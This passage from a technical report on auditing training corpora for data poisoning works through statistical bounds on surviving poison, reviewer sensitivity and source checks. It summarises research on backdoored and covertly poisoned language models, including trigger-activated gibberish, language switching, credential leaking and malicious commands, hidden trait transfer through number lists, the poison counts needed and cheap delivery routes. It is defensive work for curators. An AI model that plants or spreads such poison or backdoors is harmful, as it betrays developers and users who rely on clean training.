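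Other checks concentrate on documents that a filter has flagged or that filters disagree about. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which automatic filters disagreed. The students agreed on whether to remove a sentence 85% of the time, though some of that agreement would have happened by chance. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a language model re-labelled 1,975 documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. It confirmed only 2.7% of those the classifier had rated severe. The researchers note that this audit doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

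Some projects have a model check the data or rely on earlier filters. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes drawing random samples from each source and having a language model judge them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes combining public datasets and relying on their existing quality filters. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studies removing text related to biological threats, about 92% of pretraining documents passed a check against a list of blocked terms and received no further review.

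*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword list to filter discussion of AI out of a corpus, and the list was broad enough to flag 9.3% of the pretraining data. The researchers say this breadth gives them confidence that they removed most of the AI-related text. They may well be right, but a filter's breadth doesn't show how much it missed.

We found no corpus paper from 2025 or 2026 that gives an upper bound on how much poison survives screening, although one may exist. Most of these researchers were checking for quality or harmful content, so they had no particular reason to give one. Their work does show that reading a few hundred random items is practical, even across more than 20 languages.

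### Why confident searchers can be wrong

Blair and Maron provide the best-known evidence against trusting a searcher's impression. Two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit made 51 requests for information from a database of nearly 40,000 documents, and two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers could ask for as many revisions as they liked, and each search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the useful documents.

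Blair and Maron estimated recall for 40 of the requests, and the average was 20%. The best search found 79% of the relevant documents and the worst found less than 3%. Blair and Maron sampled documents from outside the search results, and the lawyers themselves judged these documents without knowing where they came from.

The lawyers overestimated their success because they could see only what they had found. On average, 79% of the documents in their results were relevant, so the searches seemed to be working well. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, borrows the term "fallacy of abundance" for the mistake of thinking that little remains hidden because plenty of good material was easy to find. A curator who finds a lot of poison in the flagged pool could make the same mistake.

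The missing documents often used words the searchers hadn't thought of. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, but people who may have been to blame for it tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". They probably weren't trying to evade a search engine, whereas a poisoner has a strong incentive to avoid the words a curator would search for.

The search covered one lawsuit from the late 1970s and used simple keyword software, and modern classifiers can do much better than 20%. The result still matters because experienced people with a strong interest in a complete search couldn't tell how much they had missed.

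Blair and Maron found the missing documents by drawing random samples from groups that seemed likely to contain them. If a search required four terms, Blair explains, they might sample documents that contained three of the terms but not the fourth. A curator could do something similar by reading items that only just passed the screen.

This method gave only a maximum for recall, because it left the rest of the database unsampled. The true average may have been below 20%. Blair also points out that a half-hearted search for missed documents makes recall look high. For the same reason, a spot check that finds no poison may mean that the corpus is clean or that the checker gave up early.

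### What a clean spot check proves

Suppose a curator reads 50 items from the passed pool and finds no poison. If the curator drew them at random and would recognise any poison, the exact 95% upper bound is about 57,000 surviving poisoned items, so the check rules out only a disastrous failure. Even if the screen had missed all 1,000 poisoned items in the corpus, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them 95% of the time.

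If the curator picked the 50 items by hand, the check gives no useful bound on how much poison remains. A person who opens whatever looks odd has no chance of choosing poison that looks normal, however much of it there is. Checking the first 50 items in a file has the same problem, since the poison may all be further down. Either check proves only that those 50 items are clean, and the other 979,950 could all be poisoned.

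Hand-picked items are more informative when some turn out to be poisoned. If following a lead turns up 40 poisoned items, at least 40 survived the screen, and the curator can remove them and look for more of the same kind. But the search puts no upper limit on the amount of other kinds of poison, so the curator needs a random sample to estimate that limit.

Šuppa and colleagues used both kinds of check. Their agent looked for problems, and a native speaker then labelled random samples from each group of documents it had identified. Those labels measured how many of the documents in each group were defective, but not how many defective documents the agent had missed. The only evidence about the whole corpus came from 25 randomly chosen documents, two of which were defective. With a sample that small, the true share of defective documents could have been as high as 25%.

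A curator can review suspicious items first without weakening the formal guarantee much. Suppose the curator spends 50 reviews on suspicious items, removes any poison found, freezes the corpus, and then reads 250 items at random. If those 250 are clean, the upper bound on the remaining poisoned items is about 11,700, compared with 9,700 if all 300 reviews had been random. The 50 suspicious items can't count towards the bound, but reviewing them may be the curator's best chance of finding any poison.

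## Relying on data origins because poison may be unrecognisable

Random samples and spot checks both fail if reviewers can't recognise a poisoned item when they read it. People who take this possibility seriously think the right safeguard is to control where the data comes from and who can change it, and then test the trained model for bad behaviour, rather than to count poisoned items.

### Why readers might see nothing

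The best evidence that harmful data can look harmless comes from research on training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), as developers often do. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

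In another test, the teacher had picked up harmful tendencies, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

Cloud and colleagues searched the data for traces of these traits. They read the most common outputs, asked a language model to judge the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether its answers changed. None of these methods reliably detected the traits. A curator who sampled 300 of the examples would see only lists of numbers and approve them all. It isn't clear what the curator should have counted as poisoned, since no list is more suspicious than the others.

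This effect appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same model or from closely matched ones, so an outsider would need access to a model closely related to the one they wanted to corrupt. Another worrying result comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which reports that some poison keeps its effect through every data filter it tested. The paper did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot this poison.

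Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from, as well as how the finished model behaves. The NSA and its partners likewise want developers to treat poisoning as a supply-chain problem. They recommend using authoritative sources where possible, keeping a signed record of each item's origin and every later change, and using hashes to detect altered files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and if anyone alters the file, its new hash won't match the original.

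These checks don't depend on reading the data, so they work just as well on poison that nobody could recognise. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the curator recorded it, and a signature shows who approved it, but neither shows that the file was clean to begin with.

### How much people recognise in practice

Whether human review is worth doing depends on how often readers miss real poison. The most direct evidence comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security. It examined a public service that feeds faulty text and code to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI training. The service's operator describes the output as poisoned training data.

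Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service and drew 322 at random. Three people checked each one for false facts, broken logic, and software functions that were misused or didn't exist. They found at least one defect in 219 responses, or 68%. They agreed closely, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is encouraging for human review, because careful readers recognised most of the poison in a real attack. But every document in the sample came from the service, so the readers had good reason to look for faults, and the study doesn't show how many they would have reported in ordinary documents. The other 32% may have been harmless, or they may have contained faults that the readers missed. If all 322 count as poisoned because the operator planted them, a reviewer who relied on visible defects would have a sensitivity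 of 68%.

Language models did much worse. Zhang and colleagues gave six of them the same instructions, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The best models matched the human label on 80% of the documents, but labelling every document defective would have matched on 68%. Three models marked roughly the right share of documents as defective, but they marked different documents from the people. The models had most trouble with faults that required reading a whole document, such as broken logic. All six were small or open-weight models, so stronger ones may do better.

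A public set of automatic filters for preparing code let through 93.6% of the faulty code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About 65% of the audited code that passed was defective, almost the same share as before filtering. Zhang and colleagues also tried three published poisoning attacks, and the pass rates for poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. These filters were designed to remove low-quality data rather than poison, but many corpora get no stricter check.

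Some of this material has reached sources where developers look for data. In the January to June 2026 crawls by Common Crawl, a public web archive, Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents made by anti-AI tools. Only 14 came from the poisoning service, and the rest came from traps that generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time. One page from such a trap also appeared in FineWeb, a published training dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so its effect is unknown.

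The evidence so far doesn't justify giving up on human readers. They recognised most of the poison from the deployed service, and the clearest examples of harmful data that looks innocent come from laboratory experiments. But the service was aimed at crawlers, and an attacker who expected human review would presumably disguise the poison more carefully.

### Correcting the bound for what reviewers miss

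A curator can allow for imperfect reviewers with a small change to the calculation for a clean random sample. Write s for reviewer sensitivity. As before, M is the number of surviving items, N0 is the size of the passed pool and n is the number of reviews. The chance that a random draw turns up poison and the reviewer recognises it is s × M/N0, so the chance that all n reviews report nothing is

(1 − s × M/N0)^n

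Setting this to 5% and solving for M gives

upper bound = upper bound for perfect reviewers / s

| Reviewer sensitivity | Upper bound after 300 reviews that find nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9,700 |
| 80% | 12,200 |
| 68% | 14,300 |
| 50% | 19,500 |
| 10% | 97,000 |
| 0% | None below the whole pool of 980,000 |

If reviewers carelessly miss 30% of the poison they read, the bound rises by only 43%. If they miss half, it doubles. But if they can't recognise any of it, the sample can't be used to estimate how much there is, because they would report a clean result whatever the amount.

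The sensitivity in this formula is the average over the poison that survived the screen. That may be lower than the average over all poison, because the screen has already removed many of the obvious items.

Vets use the same correction when they need to show that a disease is absent and their test is imperfect. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, from the European Food Safety Authority, plans surveys for a disease of cattle. The aim is to be 95% sure of detecting the disease if at least 3.5% of herds have it, using a blood test with an assumed sensitivity of 80%. The plan calls for 106 randomly chosen herds, and the formula shows why:

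(1 − 0.80 × 0.035)^106 ≈ 0.049

The 80% figure was hard to establish. The test caught 83% of cases under experimental conditions but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials gave 75% to 80%. If the true figure were 59%, a survey of 106 herds would miss the disease about 11% of the time instead of 5%. A curator who measures reviewers under ideal conditions could similarly overestimate how much poison they catch.

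### Testing the reviewers

To measure reviewers' sensitivity, s, a curator can slip known poisoned items in among those they review. They recognise all of 20 such items with probability s^20, which falls to 5% when s is about 86%. So a perfect score on 20 items supports a sensitivity of at least about 86%, with 95% confidence. If reviewers recognise only 15 of the 20, the lower limit is about 54%.

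Dividing 9,735 by 0.86 gives an upper bound of about 11,300. But the sample and the test of reviewers can each give a misleading result, so the curator should allow a 2.5% risk of error for each. With those allowances, and if the 20 known items count toward the 300 reviews, leaving 280 random ones, the upper bound is about 15,400.

Like planting known poison to measure a screen, this test covers only attacks the curator has thought of. Reviewers could recognise all 20 unusual trigger phrases and still be unable to recognise number lists like those of Cloud and colleagues.

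Reviewers may also do better on a test than in real work. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn and notes that it also occurs in radiologists and airport security staff.

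These experiments used images, so the effect may be larger or smaller when people read text. But poison is rarer than the targets in most of this research. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes cancer screening and baggage checks as extreme cases because well under 1% of images contain a target. In the running example, about one passed item in 10,000 is poisoned.

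Handing reviewers a separate set of 20 poisoned items and 20 clean ones is therefore a bad idea. Mixing the known items into the whole pile is more realistic, although poison would still make up nearly 7% of what reviewers read. The measured sensitivity is probably somewhat too high, so a cautious curator would round it down.

### When false alarms outnumber finds

Reviewers can also mistake clean items for poisoned ones. If they did this with 1% of clean items, 300 random reviews would produce about three false alarms but an average of only 0.03 real finds from the 100 surviving poisoned items, a ratio of about 100 to 1. If they wrongly flagged only one clean item in 1,000, the ratio would still be about 10 to 1.

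Counting false alarms as poison never makes the upper bound too low, but it can make the bound too high to be useful. Three flagged items in 300 raise it to about 25,100, even if the pool contains no poison. If a curator approves the screen only when reviewers flag nothing, a clean pool would pass only about one time in 20 at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Automatic checks can be far less accurate than that. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect invented names in code by comparing each name with a list taken from real code. The check wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names because it treated any name missing from the list as invented.

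The obvious remedy is a second, more careful look at everything that reviewers flag. With only three items flagged in 300, this takes little work, but a poisoned item could be wrongly dismissed, since considered judgements can change, as the Redgrave expert's did. The curator should give the known poisoned items the same second look and count any that are dismissed as misses, so that the measured sensitivity describes the whole procedure.

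### Sampling sources instead of items

If reviewers may not recognise poison when they read it, the curator can investigate random sources instead of reading random items. Suppose the pool that passed screening came from 5,000 sources, such as websites, suppliers or individual contributors. The curator draws 300 of them at random, investigates each one and finds nothing wrong. The hypergeometric formula gives a 95% upper bound of 48 bad sources.

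This requires investigators to recognise a bad source when they examine one. If they recognise only half, the bound rises to nearly 100, and if they recognise none, there is no bound.

A bound of 48 bad sources can allow almost as much poison as a bound of 9,735 poisoned items from reading the text. If every source supplied 196 items, 48 bad sources could have supplied about 9,400 poisoned ones. If some sources are much larger than others, the total could be far higher. The advantage of checking sources is that investigators don't have to see anything wrong with the text. They can find out who runs a source, whether it has changed hands and whether its files match earlier records. When they find a bad source, the curator can also remove everything it supplied.

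Unequal source sizes can help the curator. Suppose the 100 largest sources supplied 80% of the items and the other 4,900 supplied 40 items each. The curator could investigate all 100 large sources and a random 200 of the small ones. If all 300 are clean, at most 71 small sources are bad, and they supplied at most about 2,800 items in total. This limit is far below the 9,735 obtained by reading items, because investigating a source clears all its items at once.

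Investigating a source takes longer than reviewing an item, though. At an hour per source, 300 investigations would take 300 hours, compared with 15 hours for 300 reviews.

### Judging a source by its items

If a curator can judge a source only by reading some of its items, most of the advantage disappears. Vets often have to work this way, choosing herds first and then testing animals within each. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, a plan for monitoring a fatal disease of deer and their relatives, calls for testing 30 animals from each of 100 groups. This sample is enough to detect the disease if at least 3% of groups are infected and at least 10% of the animals in an infected group have it.

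The same plan would take 3,000 reviews, ten times the curator's budget. It would also often miss poison that an attacker had spread thinly. If 1% of the items in a large source were poisoned, a sample of 30 would contain no poisoned items about 74% of the time.

The curator can't avoid this cost by reading a few items from each of a few sources and treating them as independent. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that animals in the same herd tend to resemble each other, so each extra animal adds less information than one from a new herd. The usual correction is to divide the sample size by a "design effect":

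design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of items read from each source, and ρ measures how alike items from the same source are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If a curator reads ten items from each of 30 sources and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 reviews give about as much information as 55 independent ones.

False alarms also matter here, because one mistaken reading could lead curators to reject a whole source. *Epidemiological situation of bovine and bubaline tuberculosis in the state of Pará* describes a cattle survey in Brazil that tested 40 animals in each large herd and classed the herd as infected only if at least two tested positive. The test wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy animals, so if one positive were enough, about 18% of healthy large herds would be classed as infected. Requiring two positives cuts this to under 2%. Curators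 could use a similar rule, although it would miss a source that contained a single poisoned item.

Standard formulas can handle both levels and both kinds of error. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan* uses them to calculate how many Indian villages to visit, and how many animals to test in each, with a test that sometimes misses infections and sometimes flags uninfected animals. The curator still has to supply the error rates, which are better known for cattle tests than for people reading training data.

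### Whether a curator can recognise a bad source

Records of where data came from can expose some bad sources that reviewers would miss by reading the data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download whatever each address currently contains. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and change what people download. The NSA and its partners report that an attacker could poison some datasets this way for as little as $60. The list would still show the old, reputable address, but the changed content would not match a hash recorded when the curator made the list.

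A source's good reputation helps even less when outsiders can edit it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before they are copied and get the changes into the data before an editor reverses them. The NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest that Wikipedia copy its pages in random order, or hold recent edits for review before releasing a copy. Rating Wikipedia as a whole as good or bad would miss the problem, since most of its pages would be unaffected.

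Ordinary web crawls are the hardest case because nobody has approved an original version of each page, so there is nothing to compare a hash with. The NSA and its partners call judgements about which of the crawled domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image's caption only if it appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data until better ways of establishing trust exist.

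The CISPA study includes a case where checking origins worked and searching the content did not. Every defect the readers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents, so searching for a known defect would not have led to any others. Zhang and colleagues found the archived documents by looking up web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. A curator could block those addresses without reading a page. But other website owners can pass the service's output to crawlers under their own addresses, and a blocklist covers only the addresses somebody has reported.

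Trusting a bad source can also do more damage than its own items would alone, because some screens compare new data with a small set of examples that the curator believes to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) describes tests of five such screens, all of which performed very badly once just under 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. For one screen, a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made the results worse than guessing.

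Checks on origin can fail too, so people who favour them would also test the trained model. Draganov and colleagues found that direct questioning exposed something odd in every test of models with ordinary poison, but it also raised a false alarm in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questioning did much worse when the model had a backdoor.

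## How many surviving items a model can tolerate

In the running example, 300 clean reviews support an upper bound of about 9,700 surviving items. Whether that is low enough depends on how many poisoned items the model can train on without harm. The curator could approve the corpus after two days' reading if the model could tolerate 10,000, but a random sample of 300 is far too small if a few hundred poisoned items are enough to plant a backdoor.

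The number of reviews a curator needs also depends on whether the harm comes from the number of poisoned items or their share of the training data. A random sample measures a share, so if the share determines the harm, 300 reviews tell a curator as much about a billion items as about a million. If the harm depends on the number instead, the reviews needed grow in proportion to the corpus.

### Evidence for a fixed number

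The main evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from Souly and colleagues. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models got more data, and some of the smaller ones got half or double the usual amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input. The team trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

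The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a twentyfold smaller share didn't protect the larger models. The models also acquired the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between.

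The team's fine-tuning tests are closer to the running example. In one, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In another test, a trigger made OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo switch from English to German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to formulas Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results, that hundredfold increase in data adds only about three to five poisoned examples to the number needed.

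In the running example, the curator's screen caught 90% of the poison, but given these results, the 100 items that survived may still be enough for a simple backdoor.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, if the share of poison falls a hundredfold, a network with fixed internal features needs a trigger ten times as strong to learn the backdoor, while a network that can learn new features needs one only about three times as strong.

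### Why 250 is not a safe tolerance

Anthropic, an AI developer whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 250 as the most poisoned items that every model can withstand.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought its success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate to below 30%. However, the researchers knew which behaviour they had to undo, and a developer facing a real attack usually wouldn't.

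Other behaviours seem to take more poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to leak a user's credentials when a trigger appeared. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how many documents it takes to make a model believe a false statement. The table compares these results with Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor, which made an agent run a malicious command.

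| What the poison taught | Stage of the poisoning | Poisoned items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 worked, 100 did not | Souly and colleagues |
| German after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | Souly and colleagues |
| Leaking credentials after a trigger | Fine-tuning | Common from about 1,000, never below 750 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| A false fact | Fine-tuning | Typically 2,000 to 10,000 | *Believe It or Not* |
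| Running a malicious command after a trigger | Pretraining | Slight effect at 2,500, much larger at 500,000 | Hu and colleagues |

Pallakonda and colleagues made 161 training runs, varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. They agree with Souly and colleagues that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The backdoor failed even when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Near the threshold, its success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random starting point.

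With 2,500 poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues' agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of triggered prompts. That figure comes from a single model. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, the rate was 10% for one type of trigger and 93% for another. The 93% rate was in a model with 4 billion parameters, and the same poison produced a rate of only 13% in one with 0.6 billion. A tolerance measured on a small model may therefore be too high for a large one.

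Even for a single backdoor, the number of poisoned examples needed varies. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the number constant and found success rates from 3% to 80%, depending on the examples chosen. Most studies choose poisoned examples at random, so they may overstate how much poison a model can withstand from an attacker who chooses them carefully. The number needed also depends on training settings. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, it fell from 90 to 20 when they raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Someone who sells data may not know what settings the buyer will use.

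The attacker chooses the attack, so a curator should base the tolerance on whichever worrying behaviour takes the least poison. For a fine-tuning set, the published results point to a tolerance of perhaps 50 surviving items, or 20 to be cautious. For pretraining, 250 is too many, and 100 is the largest number with which an attack has failed in tests. Those tests all used one simple backdoor.

An attacker can plausibly get 250 poisoned documents into a pretraining corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that the attacker would need to target between 100,000 and a million web pages to do so, and describes this as feasible with automated comments.

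### Effects that depend on the share

Some kinds of harm seem to depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Draganov and colleagues used poisoned data to give models a hidden preference for a chosen subject. A training set with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned, and the larger one should have had a stronger effect if the number of poisoned examples were decisive.

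Other evidence is less clear. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a student model picked up a hidden preference from a biased teacher's data. The preference weakened as the researchers replaced 5%, 10% and then 20% of that data with trusted data, but each replacement reduced both the number and the share of biased examples. The student also learned less of what the teacher was supposed to teach it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models were fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. When given a coding prompt, they gave more harmful answers overall as the share of insecure code rose, although the trend reversed on some questions.

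*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites two more examples. In one, a hidden preference nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. Losing a quarter of the biased examples seems too small a change to explain this, so their share of the data probably mattered. The other involves preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. A general-purpose backdoor failed when less than about 5% of this data was poisoned.

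The poisoned share of the data also affects a model's ordinary quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This decline was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share, so it has no sharp threshold but shrinks as the share falls.

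Most of these effects have no planted trigger, which may explain why clean data helps. If poison is meant to change a model's behaviour everywhere, every clean example of normal behaviour counteracts it. Clean examples rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so they do little to counteract a backdoor. The preference-data backdoor doesn't fit this explanation, so a curator can't assume that every triggered attack depends only on the number of poisoned items.

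### Clean data can make poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases where a backdoor needed clean data to work. Their poisoned examples were lists of numbers from a model instructed to speak German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt included the trigger, the name Michael. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples whose prompts had other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

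Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, still without clean data, produced at most 4%. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% with 30% of the data poisoned and disappeared when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

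Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples work by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the task of listing numbers always appear together, so the model can't tell which one goes with speaking German. By default, it links German to the task, and therefore shows nothing unusual in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple formula for how much of the hidden behaviour the trigger brings out:

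L = 1 / (1 + t/P + t/(a + q × K))

Here L runs from 0 (none of the behaviour) to 1 (all of it), P is the number of poisoned examples, K is the number of clean ones, and q, from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants t and a describe how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the trigger and to the task. With the illustrative values t = 1,500 and a = 50, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76.

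The formula also shows why the number of poisoned examples still matters. Reducing them from 5,000 to 500, with the same 100,000 clean examples, lowers L to 0.25. L can't exceed 1/(1 + t/P) however much clean data there is, and removing poison always lowers it. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

The same thing happened in different settings. A small image classifier became six times as likely to misread digits marked with a trigger when the researchers added clean digits to its training data. But the effect usually occurred only when the clean data resembled the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared.

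This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to measure a tolerance by training a model on suspect data alone. The test might show no effect even though the same data could create a backdoor when a buyer mixes it with similar clean examples. Diluting suspect data with more clean data isn't a safe remedy either.

The finding may not extend to very rare poison. Clarke and colleagues report that extra clean data again weakened the effect when training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Apart from the image classifier, they tested only two small language models, and only in fine-tuning.

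### Turning a tolerance into a sample size

Certifying that fewer than m poisoned items survive in a passed pool of N0 takes roughly 3 × N0/m clean reviews. For very small tolerances this overstates the work, because reviewers don't put items back. If m items survive, a random sample of n misses them all with a probability of very nearly (1 − n/N0)^m, and setting that to 5% gives a closer figure:

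reviews needed ≈ N0 × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

The table shows how many reviews are needed for pools of several sizes if every review comes back clean. The pool in the last column is about as large as the largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments, assuming 1,000 tokens per document.

| To certify fewer than | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 100,000 | Pool of 980,000 | Pool of 260 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
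| 20 surviving items | 1,390 | 13,900 | 136,000 | 36 million |
| 50 | 580 | 5,800 | 57,000 | 15 million |
| 250 | 118 | 1,190 | 11,700 | 3.1 million |
| 1,000 | 29 | 298 | 2,930 | 778,000 |
| 10,000 | – | 29 | 293 | 77,900 |

In the running example, certifying fewer than 250 surviving items takes about 11,700 clean reviews, or 585 hours at 20 an hour. For the pretraining corpus, it takes 3.1 million reviews, which would occupy one person for nearly 80 years. Certifying that no poison survives in the running example would take 931,000 reviews, or 95% of the pool. These figures assume that reviewers recognise all the poison they read. If they recognised only 68% of it, the 11,700 reviews would rise to about 17,200.

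Finding no poisoned items in a random sample of 300 is very weak evidence that the number surviving is within a tolerance this low. If 250 poisoned items survive, a sample of that size would miss them all about 93% of the time in the running example, and 99.97% of the time in the pretraining corpus.

Even a curator who could review 11,700 items would often get no certificate. If 100 poisoned items survive, well within a tolerance of 250, a sample of 11,700 would still contain at least one of them about 70% of the time. An accept-on-zero rule approves the screen only if the sample contains no poison, so the curator would usually reject a corpus that met the tolerance. Approving such corpora more often, with the same guarantee, takes a larger sample and a rule that allows a few poisoned items in the sample.

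Choosing items more cleverly can't avoid these numbers without outside information, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound also grows in proportion to N0/m.

### Where 300 reviews are enough

If reviewers check 300 items and find no poison, they can certify that poisoned items make up less than about 1% of the pool, so the pool can be roughly 100 times as large as the tolerance. A tolerance of 250 poisoned items allows a pool of up to about 25,000, and a tolerance of 50 allows about 5,200. Many specialised fine-tuning sets are small enough for this to be useful. In a set of 1,000 examples, 138 clean reviews would be enough to certify that fewer than 20 poisoned items survive, but it may be simpler to read all 1,000, which takes about 50 hours.

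A small sample also works well against harm that requires a large share of poison, and the size of the corpus then hardly matters. To show with 95% confidence that less than 5% of a pool is poisoned, the curator needs to review only 59 items, provided none is poisoned. If reviewers check 300 items, they can find as many as eight poisoned ones and the 95% upper bound will still be below 5%. Either result would rule out the preference-data attack that failed below about 5%, provided the same threshold holds for the curator's model, but would not rule out a backdoor that needs only 50 examples.

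Random sampling on this budget is far from adequate for that kind of backdoor in a large corpus. Certifying fewer than 250 surviving items would take about 40 times as many reviews in the running example and about 10,000 times as many in the pretraining corpus. A curator therefore has to rely on assumptions about the attack or on evidence about where the data came from.

Evidence about origins can also shrink the pool that needs sampling. Suppose 955,000 of the 980,000 items came from the curator's own staff, through a process that outsiders couldn't alter, and the other 25,000 came from anonymous contributors. If the curator spends all 300 reviews on the contributors' items and finds no poison, the curator can be 95% confident that fewer than 250 of those items are poisoned. The reviews provide no evidence about the other 955,000, so any estimate for the full set depends on the curator being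 right to trust the staff.

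## Whether a bound stays valid when the test is repeated

A curator whose corpus fails an accept-on-zero test will probably repair the screen, draw a fresh sample and test again. If the curator repeats this until the corpus passes, the final result will be too optimistic. Statisticians call this sequential bias.

Suppose the curator approves a screen whenever 300 random reviews of the passed pool find no poison, and then reports the usual 95% upper bound of 9,735 surviving items. A screen that lets through slightly more than that passes about 5% of the time. If the curator's repairs achieve nothing, the chance of passing at least one of five fresh tests is

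1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

| Surviving items | Chance of passing one test | At least one of five | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,736 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 12,000 | 2.5% | 12% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

Repeating the test mostly raises the chance of passing for screens that are slightly too weak, but a very bad screen still rarely passes. The 23% is also a worst case, because it assumes that all five versions of the screen let through too much poisoned data. If the first repair works, only the first test could have approved a bad screen. A curator can't count on this, though, since a repair based on one or two poisoned items may catch only similar items.

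The penalty-free series of tests that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow doesn't cover a curator who repairs and retests, because it starts with the strictest screen. The curator starts with a looser screen and tightens it until a test passes, so each inadequate version has its own 5% chance of approval.

### Why stopping at the goal falls short

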